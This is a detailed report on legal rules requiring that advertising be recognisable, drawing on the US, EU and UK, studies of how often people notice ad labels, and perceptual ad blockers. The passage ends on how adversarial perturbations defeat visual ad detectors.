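# Recognisability rules in advertising and the disclosure of AI-generated content: what they can limit and what they miss

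## The rule that people must be able to tell an advertisement is one

In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, advertisers must let people know that what they are reading, watching or hearing is an advertisement. This duty appears in statutes, regulators' guidance and the advertising industry's own codes. The wording varies, but the test is always whether an ordinary member of the audience can tell the ad from the surrounding content. This report calls any such duty a recognisability rule. American regulators were applying one to newspapers in 1967, long before a program might have written the copy. Lawmakers have since added separate duties to disclose content generated by artificial intelligence (AI), including those in the EU's AI Act.

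A British case illustrates how the older rule works. In October 2015 the entertainment and news website BuzzFeed carried a page headed "14 Laundry Fails We've All Experienced". The page was an advertisement for Dylon Colour Catcher, a laundry product, but it looked like any other BuzzFeed article, with photographs and social media posts of washing gone wrong. The words "Brand Publisher" appeared near the top, next to the Dylon name and logo, and a line at the very bottom thanked Colour Catcher for saving everyone from themselves. Someone complained to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the self-regulatory body for British advertising.

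BuzzFeed pointed out that it had flagged the piece with yellow labels ("PROMOTED BY", "ADVERTISER") on its home page and in its search listings, and that its editorial articles carried a reporter's name and picture. The ASA accepted that a reader who clicked through from one of those listings would know the piece was commercial. But people also reach such pages by other routes, so the page itself had to make this clear at once. The ASA considered that the "Brand Publisher" label was not particularly prominent and did not tell readers that the content was commercial. The only sanction was an instruction to BuzzFeed and Henkel, the company behind Dylon, not to run the ad again in that form and to use a different label.

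The label on the Colour Catcher page was perceptible, meaning that a person could see it without any tool. It failed because a reader could see it and still not realise that the page was an ad. The complaint was not about whether Colour Catcher works.

Native advertising is made to look or read like the editorial content around it, and it is lawful as long as people can tell that it is advertising. Covert advertising is persuasion by someone who is paid or has a stake in the outcome, aimed at an audience that does not know it is advertising. Dylon's page was designed as native advertising, but its weak label made it covert for some readers.

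### Why the source matters

People discount a message once they know that its source has something to sell. The fullest official account of this reasoning is the *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2016), which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, issued in December 2015 and published in the Federal Register the following April. Knowing who is behind a message affects how much weight people give it and, according to the FTC's summary for businesses, whether they want to open, click or read it at all. A disguised ad can therefore lead people to believe claims they would otherwise have doubted, or to spend time on an ad they would otherwise have skipped. The policy statement describes publishers offering native formats in order to reach people who skip or block ordinary ads.

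The FTC treats a misleading ad format as deceptive even if every claim about the product is true, and it has brought cases over format alone. It takes consumers' preferences as given and does not ask whether they are right to distrust advertising.

One exception is paid product placement in a television show that makes no objective claim about the product. The FTC thinks disclosure would probably not change anyone's decisions in this case, because there is no claim for a viewer to discount. That reasoning deals well enough with the risk that viewers will believe a claim they should doubt. It is less convincing about what viewers choose to watch, since some might well avoid a programme they knew was full of paid placements.

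### The United States: the impression a reader takes away

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in ...". It doesn't mention recognisability, so the FTC derives the requirement that ads be recognisable from the word "deceptive". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect what they decide or do. In judging an ad, the agency considers the "net impression" created by the ad as a whole.

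The 1967 case concerned a newspaper column on local restaurants that described how the kitchen prepared a meal, who the head waiter was and whether guests could dance. The FTC concluded that readers would take the column for independent reporting, and that printing the price of the meal did not change this. It suggested printing the word "ADVERTISEMENT" in clear type close to the column. In the 1990s, a bookseller posted people what looked like a book review torn from a magazine, on glossy paper with a ripped left edge and part of an unrelated article on the back. An apparently handwritten note stuck to it greeted the recipient by first name and continued, "Try this. It works! J." Each detail is trivial alone, but together they gave the impression that an acquaintance had come across an independent review.

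The FTC judges an ad by the impression it gives, so no particular wording guarantees compliance. A disclosure is adequate if reasonable consumers then recognise the ad as an ad. The FTC can act if an ad misleads a significant minority of them, and when an advertiser targets a particular group, the agency considers how ordinary members of that group would understand the ad. If a headline in a news feed passes for journalism, a disclosure on the page it links to comes too late.

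Under the same test, some ads need no label. A picture of a sports car with an invitation to come and drive it is obviously an ad, even in a column of news stories. For other ads, a label may not be enough. The FTC acknowledged in 1967 that a format might copy a news article so exactly "as to render the caption 'ADVERTISEMENT' meaningless". In 2015 it observed that digital publishers could easily and cheaply match an ad to its surroundings.

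The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) give more detail on paid recommendations. They define an endorsement as a promotional message that consumers are likely to take for the view of someone other than the advertiser. If the endorser has a connection to the seller that the audience would not expect, the disclosure of it must be "clear and conspicuous", which the FTC defines as hard to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. The disclosure must be visible if the claim is made in pictures and audible if the claim is spoken. Online, it should be "unavoidable", so an influencer fails this standard by mentioning the sponsor only on a profile page or by putting the notice behind a link labelled "more". Using a platform's own disclosure tool does not meet the standard if the tool shows the notice in small white text on a pale background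 for five seconds.

The Guides are the FTC's interpretation of section 5 and do not have the force of a statute. But under section 5 itself, advertisers, endorsers, advertising agencies, public relations firms and review brokers may all be liable. Storey, Reisman and colleagues (2017), who are computer scientists, point out in *The Future of Ad Blocking* that a publisher that enabled the deception could face secondary liability.

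Penalties for breaking this rule are often mild. In March 2015 the retailer Lord & Taylor paid for an article in the online fashion magazine Nylon and approved a post on Nylon's Instagram account, neither of which disclosed the payment. It also gave 50 influencers the same paisley dress and between $1,000 and $4,000 each to post pictures of themselves in it. According to the FTC, the influencers' posts reached 11.4 million Instagram users in two days, and the dress sold out. In a settlement, the company agreed not to pass off paid advertising as independent, to disclose its connections with endorsers and to monitor its campaigns. The FTC announced no fine, though each later breach of a final order could bring a penalty of up to $16,000 at the time. This was a weak deterrent because the campaign had already sold out the dress.

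### The European Union: intent, sponsor and platform

EU law states the rule explicitly in several places. Article 6 of the European Union's *Directive 2000/31/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2000), usually known as the e-Commerce Directive, requires an online commercial communication to be "clearly identifiable as such". The person or company behind it must also be clearly identifiable, which is a separate duty because readers can recognise a page as an ad without knowing whose it is. The directive defines a commercial communication broadly, as any communication designed to promote a firm's goods, services or image, directly or indirectly. The definition excludes material that somebody compiled independently of the firm, particularly if nobody paid for it.

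The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, applies offline as well as online. Under Article 7(2), failing to identify the commercial intent of a practice is a misleading omission if the context does not already make that intent apparent and the failure is likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision about a purchase that they would not otherwise have made.

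That condition does not apply to the practices listed in Annex I of the directive, which count as unfair in all circumstances. Point 11 covers editorial content that a trader has paid for without making this clear. Point 22 covers traders who pose as consumers. Amendments in 2019 added fake consumer reviews and hidden advertising in search results to the list, according to EU Monitor's summary.

A directive binds governments, which write it into national law, so enforcement is national. Under the 2005 directive, courts or authorities must be able to order a trader to stop, even without proof that anyone lost money or that the trader acted deliberately or carelessly. Competitors may bring cases. Each country sets its own penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

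Article 26 of the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 puts a duty on online platforms themselves. For every ad a platform shows, each individual user must be able to identify, clearly and in real time, that it is an ad, on whose behalf it appears and, if someone else paid for it, who paid. National authorities called Digital Services Coordinators supervise the platforms together with the European Commission.

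Posts by users are a harder case, because the platform may not know that the user was paid. Article 26(2) requires the platform to give users a tool for declaring that a post is commercial, and to display a notice once they have done so. Auditors appear to read this as the Act's rule on influencers, according to the DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*. Its weakness is that the platform's duty to display a notice begins only when the influencer makes the declaration, which a covert advertiser will not do.

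### The United Kingdom and the industry's own rules

Dylon's page broke rule 2.1 of the CAP Code, which says "Marketing communications must be obviously identifiable as such." The Committee of Advertising Practice, an industry body, writes the code, and the ASA applies it. Neighbouring rules say that people must be able to recognise a marketing email without opening it, and that both publishers and marketers must make clear when an article is an advertorial. For broadcasting, the ASA's *Recognition of advertising* says the audience should "quickly recognise" the message as an advertisement. Most ads meet this requirement without any effort because their content and placement make them recognisable. The ASA's *Recognising ads advertisement features* explains that advertorials are more difficult because they so closely resemble editorial writing.

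The code is backed by Schedule 20 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* (2024), which came into force in April 2025 and repeats the EU's ban on undisclosed paid editorial content almost word for word. According to the law firm Hill Dickinson's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* (2025), the Competition and Markets Authority, a government regulator, can now penalise businesses without first going to court. An advertorial like Dylon's could therefore now lead to a penalty as well as an instruction to change the label.

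Self-regulation of this kind extends well beyond Britain. The preface to the International Chamber of Commerce's *ICC Advertising and Marketing Communications Code* (2018) traces it to 1937, when the chamber issued its first advertising code. National codes have drawn on the chamber's code ever since. The current edition, from 2024, keeps the principle that people should be able to tell marketing from other content, whatever the medium.

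The industry also has a small symbol, the AdChoices icon, which usually appears on behavioural advertising, meaning ads selected based on what a person has done online. Advertisers in North America and Europe use it. It has not succeeded as a message to the public, since most consumers were unfamiliar with it when Storey and colleagues wrote in 2017. But it looks much the same wherever it appears, which makes it useful to software.

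### Three different facts to disclose

All of these rules concern one fact, that somebody with an interest is behind the message, usually because they paid for it. A disclosure about AI may instead concern the fact that a machine made the content, or that the person is talking to a machine. Each of these three facts can be true without the others, though they are easily confused under the word "transparency".

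Whether content is advertising, whether AI generated it, and whether someone is talking to a machine are separate questions. A copywriter's advertorial is paid for and written entirely by a human. A picture of a castle generated for a friend's birthday card is machine-made but is not an advertisement. A bank's automated help line may read out sentences that the bank's staff wrote years ago, so the customer is talking to a machine but hearing human work. If a chatbot recommends a hotel because the hotel pays for recommendations, a notice that the customer is talking to an AI would be accurate but would omit the fact the customer most needs, which is that the hotel paid.

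Conversely, a label can identify an advertisement without disclosing that its content is AI-generated. Readers who see "Sponsored" above a glowing testimonial from a customer created with an image generator learn to discount the praise, but not that the customer doesn't exist. American law covers this case to some extent, since the FTC counts fake positive reviews as endorsements and extends the term "endorser" to a party that only appears to be an individual. But the testimonial is wrongful because nobody had the experience it describes, and it would be just as wrongful if a person had forged it without AI.

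The reason for disclosing advertising also only partly applies to AI-generated content. When readers learn that an advertiser paid for an article, they know which way it is likely to lean. If they learn that a machine produced a chart or a paragraph, they find out nothing about whose interest it serves and little about whether it is accurate.

The disclosures described so far are labels, which are notices that people can see or hear, such as "Sponsored" or "AI-generated". The "prominent markings" in the Digital Services Act are also labels in this sense. A mark is a signal meant for software, and people usually cannot perceive it. Examples include signed metadata attached to a file and watermarks, which are patterns built into the content itself so that software can later identify its source. A detector is software that classifies content by whether it is an ad or whether it is AI-generated.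 Recognisability rules require neither marks nor detectors, since their standard is whether a person would recognise the ad as an ad.

Storey and colleagues saw a technical consequence in this rule for ad-blocking software, which advertisers try to evade by disguising the code behind their ads. If the law obliges advertisers to keep ads recognisable to people, then a program that looks only at what people see should be able to recognise them too, and an advertiser who disguised an ad well enough to defeat the program would risk breaking the law. This suggests that an old consumer protection rule might also limit concealment by AI, but only where a person sees the deceptive content and is able to recognise it as deceptive.

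## What "recognisable" means, and how often people recognise advertising

To recognise an advertisement, a person has to perceive it, notice a cue that it is advertising, understand the cue, and conclude that they are looking at an ad. The cue may be a label, a logo or a sales pitch. Recognition can fail at any of these four steps. Perceiving the content is the weakest condition, and identifying it as advertising is the strongest because it depends on the other three.

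Suppose a film contains a single frame showing a soft drink. At 25 frames a second, the drink is on screen for a twenty-fifth of a second, with other pictures directly before and after it. Most viewers will not consciously perceive it, so they cannot recognise it as advertising. Printing "Advertisement" across the frame would not help, because they would miss the word too.

A grey "Ad" tag in the corner of a video is perceptible because anyone who looks at it can read it, but most people are looking at something else. In an interview about such tags in Ipsos MORI's *Research on the Labelling of Influencer Advertising* (2019), which the ASA commissioned, a woman from Nottingham said of "#ad" that "three characters can be easily missed".

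The abbreviation "#sp", for "sponsored", fails in a different way, because few people know it. Only 11% of the social media users in Ipsos MORI's survey recalled ever seeing it, and nearly half of those were not confident that they could explain it. Guesses at its meaning included "special", "spot on" and "starting price". One man in Swansea noticed the tag on a post and took it for the initials of the person who posted it.

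A reader can also understand a cue and still fail to identify the ad. Suppose a bank writes an article that runs under the heading "Presented by", followed by the bank's name. The reader understands that the bank has paid for something. But banks also present concerts and exhibitions that other people create, so the reader can reasonably suppose that the bank paid to have its name at the top and that a reporter wrote the article.

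An ad can meet all four conditions without a label. The sports car ad that the FTC regards as obviously an ad does so because the picture and the invitation to come and drive are themselves cues.

### Bans on subliminal techniques

Some rules require only that people be able to perceive the content. The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which covers television, video on demand and video-sharing platforms, has such a rule in Article 9(1)(b), which bans subliminal techniques in commercial communications. Article 9(1)(a) is an ordinary recognisability rule, which requires commercial communications to be "readily recognisable as such". The soft drink frame would break both rules.

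The EU's AI Act has a narrower ban. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has prohibited AI systems that deploy "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", but only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. One example in the recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, is sounds and images that people cannot perceive. The article also covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", which may be visible, so only its subliminal part is about perceptibility. According to the recitals, common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

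An advertiser can comply fully with a ban on subliminal techniques and still deceive readers about the purpose of its content. Readers could see every word of Dylon's laundry article, but that did not make its purpose clear.

Conversely, viewers may know that they are watching a commercial and still miss one frame inside it. A ban on subliminal techniques therefore offers protection that a label cannot, but it does not protect against advertorials.

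### Whose recognition counts

Most recognisability rules ask for the strongest condition, that people can identify the content as advertising. They differ on who those people are.

EU consumer law tests a commercial practice against the average consumer, whom the EU's Court of Justice describes in its case law as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". If a trader aims a practice at a particular group, the test becomes the average member of that group. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also protects groups who are especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, if the trader could reasonably have foreseen the effect on them. In a 2024 case involving the Italian lender Compass Banca, the court added that cognitive biases may impair even an average consumer's decisions.

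The directive's recitals also state that the average consumer test "is not a statistical test". National courts and authorities judge for themselves how the average consumer would react. In Europe, a survey in which nine out of ten readers fail to recognise an ad is therefore evidence, but not conclusive, because a judge may think that a reasonably observant reader would have seen the label. In the United States the same survey ought to count heavily against the advertiser, since the FTC needs only a significant minority of reasonable consumers to have been misled.

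American policy also treats children separately. The FTC cites its own 1970 statement on television ads, under which a disclosure that corrects a misleading claim made to children must be able to attract their attention and be understandable to them. In the terms used here, the disclosure is judged by whether children can notice and understand it.

| Rule | What the audience must be able to do | Whose response counts |
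|---|---|---|
| Audiovisual Media Services Directive, Article 9(1)(b) | Perceive the content | Viewers generally |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a), subliminal techniques | Perceive the content | The people whose behaviour the system distorts |
| FTC Endorsement Guides, "clear and conspicuous" | Notice and understand the disclosure | Ordinary consumers |
| FTC policy on ad formats | Identify the ad | Reasonable consumers, or ordinary members of a targeted group |
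| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, Article 7(2) | Identify the commercial intent | The average consumer, or the average member of a targeted or vulnerable group |
| Digital Services Act, Article 26 | Identify the ad in real time | Each individual user |
| CAP Code, rule 2.1 | Identify the ad, "obviously" | The ad's audience |

The CAP Code and the e-Commerce Directive both use the word "identifiable", which describes whether people could recognise an ad. A regulator might therefore find an ad identifiable even though most people scrolled past the label. The FTC is stricter, at least on paper, because it judges a disclosure by "whether reasonable consumers perceive the ad as advertising". Researchers have been trying for about a decade to find out whether people actually do.

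### Search results and sponsored articles

The older American experiments tested search ads and native articles on pages that have since changed, but they still show most clearly how a visible label can fail to make people recognise advertising.

In 2014 and 2015 FTC staff showed people web pages containing ads and recorded their eye movements. One group saw the pages as they were and another saw the same pages with better disclosures. The staff published the results in 2017 as *Blurred Lines*. According to a summary by the law firm Covington & Burling, *FTC Studies Effectiveness of Disclosures in Contexts of Search Engines* (2018), the study had 48 participants, and the pages included Google and Bing results and articles from Time and the Chicago Tribune. Staff made modest improvements to the disclosures, moving labels above or to the left of the ad, darkening the text, drawing borders and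 replacing phrases such as "Brand Publishing" with "Ad".

Another law firm, DWT, reported in *FTC Issues Staff Report on Consumer Recognition of Paid Advertising* (2018) that recognition rose by 21 percentage points. Many participants still missed ads, particularly native ads that closely resembled the articles around them or ran in publications with a strong journalistic reputation. Others took any search result that promoted a business for an ad, even if nobody had paid for it.

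The study was small, and the staff running it used their own judgement to decide whether each participant had recognised an ad. They also changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the 21 points came from the wording and how much from the borders. The result still supports the general claim that better labels help.

*Going Native* (2016), by Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans, reports two experiments that examined the position and wording of ad labels separately. Readers recognised the ad more often when the label used the word "advertising" or "sponsored", and when it was in the middle or at the bottom of the page instead of at the top. Eye tracking indicated that position mattered largely because it affected whether people looked at the label at all, since a reader heading for the headline skips whatever is above it. Yet most publishers put the label at the top of the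 page, as Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News* points out.

The most discouraging figures come from Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018), in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*. In early 2017 they surveyed a representative sample of 800 American adults. Most read a real native ad for Bank of America, a 515-word article called "America's Smartphone Obsession Extends to Online Banking", on a page from Vox, the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal. A small comparison group read the same text presented as ordinary journalism, with a reporter's byline and a display ad in the middle.

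The researchers varied the label's wording, its design and whether it appeared with the bank's logo. The wording was "partner content", "sponsored content" or, most explicitly, a statement that the content was a paid advertisement from the bank. The type was either small and pale grey on white, or large on a red rectangle with a drop shadow.

Of those who read the native ad, 9% recognised it as advertising. "Partner content" produced 3.4% recognition and the most explicit wording 12.0%. The red rectangle produced 11.0% against 5.5% for the grey type. Adding the logo made a smaller difference, from 6.6% to 10.5%, which was only marginally significant. So explicit wording more than tripled recognition and still left 88% of readers unaware that they were reading an ad. (That 88% includes readers who saw the explicit wording in pale grey, so the two improvements together may have done somewhat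 better.)

After participants had read the article and done an unrelated task, the researchers asked whether there had been any advertising on the page, without pointing to the article, and then where it was and why they thought so. About half said there had been some. But a reader who thinks of advertising as banners and boxes might have understood the label and still answered no, as Amazeen and Wojdynski acknowledge. Some people may also have recognised the ad while reading and forgotten about it ten minutes later. The true figure is probably higher than 9%, but it would have to be several times higher to be reassuring.

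Younger and better educated readers were better at recognising the advertising. These results fit poorly with the legal standard of the average consumer, since a "reasonably observant" reader would apparently have belonged to a small minority of this sample.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (2020), which pooled 57 data sets from 61 papers, also found that disclosure increases recognition and resistance to the message. It distinguished recognising sponsored content from understanding it, and found that recognition improved people's memory but only understanding changed their evaluation. If disclosure is meant to let people discount what an interested party tells them, getting them to notice a label is not enough.

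### Influencer posts

British research has concentrated on influencers, whose paid posts appear among unpaid ones written in the same style. In March 2019 Ipsos MORI surveyed 2,300 people aged 13 to 64, including 301 under 18. Most of them saw twelve posts for ten seconds each and rated each one from 1 (definitely not an advert) to 10 (definitely an advert). The researchers counted a 9 or a 10 as "definitely an ad".

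On that measure, an average of 32% of adults identified the influencer posts in their original form. The researchers then added, reworded or moved labels, and the best version of each post averaged 41%. Two ordinary ads from Neutrogena and Ikea averaged 61%, which is also low given that neither was disguised.

Placement made an obvious difference. When the researchers put "#ad" in the middle of a string of hashtags, 30% of participants identified the post as advertising, against 29% with no label. Adding "#Advert" in white lettering to a Snapchat picture by the YouTuber Zoe Sugg raised the figure from 34% to 57%. The same word in black raised it to 50%.

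Teenagers recognised ads about as well as adults on most posts, but did worse with some labels. When a nutritionist's post ended with "#paidpartnership", 29% of adults were sure they had seen an ad, compared with 13% of 13- to 17-year-olds. Teenagers were also less confident about explaining "gifted", which some respondents took to mean talented.

Ipsos MORI did not know whether the brands had paid for the influencer posts it used in this study, so it could measure whether a label changed people's minds but not whether they were right.

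*Consumer Awareness and Understanding of Influencer Marketing* (2025) describes a new experiment that the ASA commissioned from the research firm MTM. The 1,900 participants, aged 13 to 64, scrolled through an imitation Instagram or TikTok feed and pressed a button to classify each post as "Definitely an ad", "Maybe an ad" or "Not an ad". The feed mixed eight influencer ads with brands' own ads, genuine reviews and other posts. Each participant saw four of the influencer ads, and the researchers varied only the label on each.

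People chose "definitely an ad" for 74% of brand ads and 54% of influencer ads. The apparent improvement since 2019 is weak evidence that recognition has improved, because the two surveys used different scales and posts, and showed the posts in different ways.

Participants called genuine reviews "definitely an ad" 51% of the time, almost as often as they did actual ads (54%), so they could hardly tell the two apart. Nearly two-thirds mistook one review post that praised products from several brands for an ad, and two in five were sure that a BBC News post was an ad. The researchers tested only four reviews, and people might have mistaken other reviews for ads less often. False alarms were much rarer in 2019, when between 3% and 12% of Ipsos MORI's participants called posts that were not ads "definitely an ad", but those posts mentioned no brand or product. A recognition rate means little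 without the false alarm rate, which depends on how much the other posts resemble ads.

People seem to recognise advertising by its salesmanship. In a post for the retailer Boots, the influencer repeatedly named the products, praised each of them and waved them at the camera. Without a label, 82% of viewers were sure it was an ad, and none of the labels made a significant difference. For a post of travel pictures featuring clothes from Gap, with no visible logo, the figure was 29% without a label and 31% with "AD" at the start of the caption. It was 46% with Instagram's own "Paid partnership" notice, which appears where users are used to seeing the word "Sponsored".

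Across all eight posts, people recognised the advertising 57% of the time with either "AD" at the start of the caption or "Paid partnership", compared with 49% with no label. "#gifted" did no better than no label, at 48%. TikTok's "Commission paid" notice raised recognition by about eight points, much the same as "AD". Its rate was higher, at 70%, because it ran only on the four TikTok posts, which averaged about 62% with no label.

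Eye-tracking research on social media suggests why these gains are so small. *Blending in or standing out* (2025) describes a "native ad blindness" in which people scan a feed quickly and judge posts by minimal signals, so a label has very little time to have an effect.

### Is this only a problem of enforcement?

The ASA's view is roughly that these numbers show how badly advertisers follow the rule but are not evidence against the rule itself. Its *Consumer Awareness and Understanding of Influencer Marketing* (2026), a summary of the 2025 research, says that the findings do not suggest the existing rules are "unclear or inappropriate", and calls for greater clarity in how people apply them.

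There is good support for this. Many of the failures above involved labels that no regulator would accept, such as pale grey type, "#sp" and an "#ad" lost among hashtags. The FTC's staff gained 21 points with quick, simple design changes. Some influencers still do not label their ads at all, although the ASA's *Public want influencer ads to be clearly labelled, new research shows* reports that compliance is improving.

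Enforcement might also make people less likely to mistake genuine reviews for ads. At present, viewers can infer almost nothing from a missing label, because so many ads lack one. If nearly every ad carried a label, people could learn to treat an unlabelled review as probably genuine. An experiment on a single post can't measure this effect.

But good labels also failed in the experiments. Of the people who saw an influencer ad with "AD" at the start of the caption, 57% were sure it was an ad and another 18% thought it might be. The remaining quarter said it was not an ad. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys quotes the ASA as acknowledging that, in its earlier research, a significant percentage of participants could not identify posts as "definitely an ad" even though the labelling followed the ASA's position. It is also hard to see what more an enforcement officer could have asked of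 the label on the bank's article, which was in large type on a red rectangle.

Participants in the 2025 survey also knew that their task was to spot ads, so people probably recognise ads less often in ordinary life, when they aren't looking for them.

A defender of the rule can correctly reply that, under the FTC's wording, an ad people fail to identify breaks the rule whatever its label looks like. The advertiser in Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment could not use the red rectangle as a defence if nearly nine readers in ten still took the page for journalism. But this reply changes what enforcement would involve, because if the best available label leaves most readers mistaken, the regulator has to object to the imitation itself. The FTC foresaw this in 1967, when it warned that a caption might be meaningless above a perfect copy of a news article. Regulators seldom go that far, and the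 ASA, for example, told BuzzFeed and Henkel to use a different label.

The evidence suggests that this puts the effort in the wrong place, because the way an ad is made affects recognition far more than its label does. In the 2025 experiment, a clear label raised recognition by about eight points on average, while recognition of the most and least obvious unlabelled posts differed by 53 points.

Publishers have little reason to adopt stricter labels voluntarily, because they fare better when a label satisfies the regulator but readers don't notice it. Amazeen and Wojdynski found that readers who recognised the bank's article as an ad rated the publisher's credibility at 3.93 on a seven-point scale, against 4.46 among those who did not. Readers who missed the label thought no worse of the publisher than readers who had seen an ordinary display ad.

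So the objection is right about the wording of most recognisability rules but overstates how well labels work. This also weakens Storey and colleagues' argument that software can rely on those rules to find ads. The law has not kept native articles recognisable to most people, and a program that did only as well as the readers in these experiments would miss most of them. A program does have an advantage over those readers, because it can read every label on the page.

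## Whether software can find whatever people can recognise

Because software can read every label, a recognisability rule might help it more than it helps people. In 2017 Storey and colleagues designed an ad blocker around this idea and called the approach perceptual ad blocking. Set out as premises, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The law requires advertisers to keep ads recognisable to people.
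2. Advertisers comply.
3. People recognise an ad by cues in its visible content, such as a label, a logo or a sales pitch.
4. Software can detect any cue that a person can.
5. Therefore no ad that complies with the law can escape the software, and few ads fail to comply.

### Filter lists and Facebook's change of code

Most ad blockers at the time relied on filter lists, whose rules identify ads by their web addresses or by the code of the page around them. One rule in EasyList, the most prominent list, hid anything named "Ad3Right" in the code of any page. Another hid the logos at the foot of Liverpool Football Club's website. EasyList's volunteers added about 21,600 rules and removed about 10,000 in 2015.

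Readers never see the things these rules refer to. If a website renames "Ad3Right", the rule stops working, but the page looks the same.

In August 2016 Facebook went further, giving the outer block of every ad in the news feed the same code as the outer block of an ordinary post and moving all the differences inside. Adblock Plus, a popular blocker, could pick out a block of a page by its own code or that of the larger blocks around it, but not by anything inside it. Adblock Plus found a leftover difference within days, but Facebook removed it. When Storey and colleagues wrote their paper the following year, Adblock Plus still could not block ads in the news feed. They report that the change contributed to a 22% rise in Facebook's desktop advertising revenue, worth about $1 billion a year, while desktop use was falling.

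Facebook repeatedly scrambled its code, but the word "Sponsored" stayed on every ad, where users could read it. Facebook could not remove the label without risking action by regulators.

### How the prototype worked

The prototype was a browser extension that looked for the visible label and was designed to ignore addresses and page code. It first searched the page for containers, meaning blocks of the right size and position to hold an ad. On Facebook these were blocks 450 to 550 pixels wide with a border on each side, or narrower blocks in the sidebar. It then searched each container for signs of disclosure. Fuzzy image matching compared pictures with a stored icon, allowing for small variations, and character recognition read any words the publisher had drawn as an image. A last component simulated a click on a link to check whether it led to a page explaining the ad.

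The extension highlighted ads instead of removing them because the researchers wanted to avoid the debate over whether ad blocking is ethical. It found all 50 ads in a Facebook sample. On 100 news sites, it found 208 of the 212 ads that carried the AdChoices icon, with three false alarms among 241 other items. The part specific to AdChoices took only 28 lines of code, on top of a shared library of several hundred.

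These are good results for finding labels, but software that looks for labels misses ads that don't have them. Storey and colleagues also found that 107 of 173 ads on 20 news sites, or just over 60%, had the AdChoices icon. (One passage in the paper gives the total as 183.) Another 29 had some other disclosure, and 37 had none. A perfect AdChoices detector would have missed nearly four ads in ten.

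The paper predicts 100% recall, meaning that the software would find every ad covered by a particular disclosure standard, provided the standard is unambiguous and advertisers follow it. This prediction excludes unlabelled ads, including those so obvious that the law requires no label, such as the FTC's example of the sports car. Storey and colleagues hoped that better computer vision would eventually find ads by their content, whether or not anyone had labelled them.

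They also expected labels to change slowly. An advertiser can move an ad to a new web address in a moment, but replacing an icon that hundreds of companies share takes negotiation and approval. There were also only a few labelling standards, so a programmer could keep up with them.

Storey's co-author Arvind Narayanan reported in the comments under their blog post that Facebook had twice tried to break the extension anyway. The second attempt worked for a while because the extension accidentally relied on page code when it searched for containers.

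That was a programming slip, but a hard one to avoid, because software can work with page code much more easily than with pictures. AI agents that browse the web for their users also rely on page code. Nitu and Mühle (2025), in *Machine-Readable Ads*, ran 300 trials with agents built on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agents ignored purely visual calls to action, which a person would have had no difficulty recognising, and clicked on banners only when the code also contained a button or a text label.

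To escape Facebook's tricks entirely, a detector has to work from the finished picture on the screen. Adblock Plus began such a project, Sentinel, which used a neural network to locate ads in screenshots of Facebook. *MANA* (2026) describes a similar system, which sends AI agents through the screens of mobile apps to look for ads. In tests, visual clues proved indispensable, and the detection rate fell below 60% when the researchers removed the system's ability to reason about context.

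### Changing a picture so that only the software is fooled

A detector that works from the picture is exposed to a different kind of attack, the adversarial example, which is an input changed slightly, often invisibly to people, so that the detector misclassifies it. Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues applied this technique to perceptual ad blockers in *AdVersarial* (2018).

A computer stores a picture as a long list of numbers, x, which give the brightness of each colour at each pixel. The attacker adds a list of small changes, δ, to produce a new picture, x + δ. To keep the changes invisible, the attacker limits the size of each one to at most ε, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Screens usually show each colour on a scale from 0 to 255, so a limit of 4/255 means that no value changes by more than four steps.

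Within that limit, the attacker looks for the changes that do the most damage. The usual method is projected gradient descent, which needs a loss function, L, that gets smaller as the attack gets closer to succeeding. For an ad that is trying to escape, L could simply be the detector's confidence that the picture is an ad. The method repeats two steps:

- Calculate the gradient of L(x + δ), which shows for every number in the picture whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss, and by how much. Move δ a little way in the direction that reduces the loss.
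- Check δ against the limit. If any change has grown larger than ε, cut it back to ε. This is the projection.

After enough rounds, the detector's confidence usually drops below the level at which it reports an ad.

Such small changes can matter because their effects add up. Suppose, to simplify greatly, that a detector scores a picture by multiplying each number in it by a weight and adding up the results. A colour picture of 416 by 416 pixels contains 519,168 numbers. If every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, then moving every number by 4/255 in whichever direction lowers the score reduces it by 519,168 × 0.001 × 4/255, or about 8. Neural networks are more complicated than this, but many behave roughly like such a sum when the changes to the picture are very small.

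A perturbation calculated for one ad may not work on the next, so a publisher with thousands of pages might have to calculate a new one for each ad. A universal perturbation avoids this. To find one, the attacker collects many pictures, x₁, x₂ and so on, and looks for a single δ that minimises the sum of the losses L(xᵢ + δ). That δ then works on most new pictures as well.

### Seven ad detectors and a radio

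Tramèr and colleagues attacked seven visual detectors. Two came from the 2017 prototype, and one was SIFT, an older matching algorithm that compares edges and corners. The other four were neural networks. One of these was part of Percival, an ad blocker built into the browser, and the researchers trained another to imitate Sentinel on news sites.

| Detector | What it looks for | Change the attacker made | Success |
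|---|---|---|---|
| Average hash (2017 prototype) | AdChoices logo | Up to three transparent rows and columns | 100% |
| Character recognition (2017 prototype) | The word "AdChoices" | Faint noise on the logo | 100% |
| SIFT | AdChoices logo with text | Faint noise on the logo | 100% |
| Network trained on the logo | AdChoices logo inside a frame | At most 4/255 per value | 100% |
| Network trained on ads | An ad inside a frame | At most 2/255 per value | 100% |
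| Percival | A large ad inside a frame | At most 2/255 per value | 100% |
| Sentinel-style network | Ads anywhere in a screenshot | A 99% transparent mask over the page | 100% |

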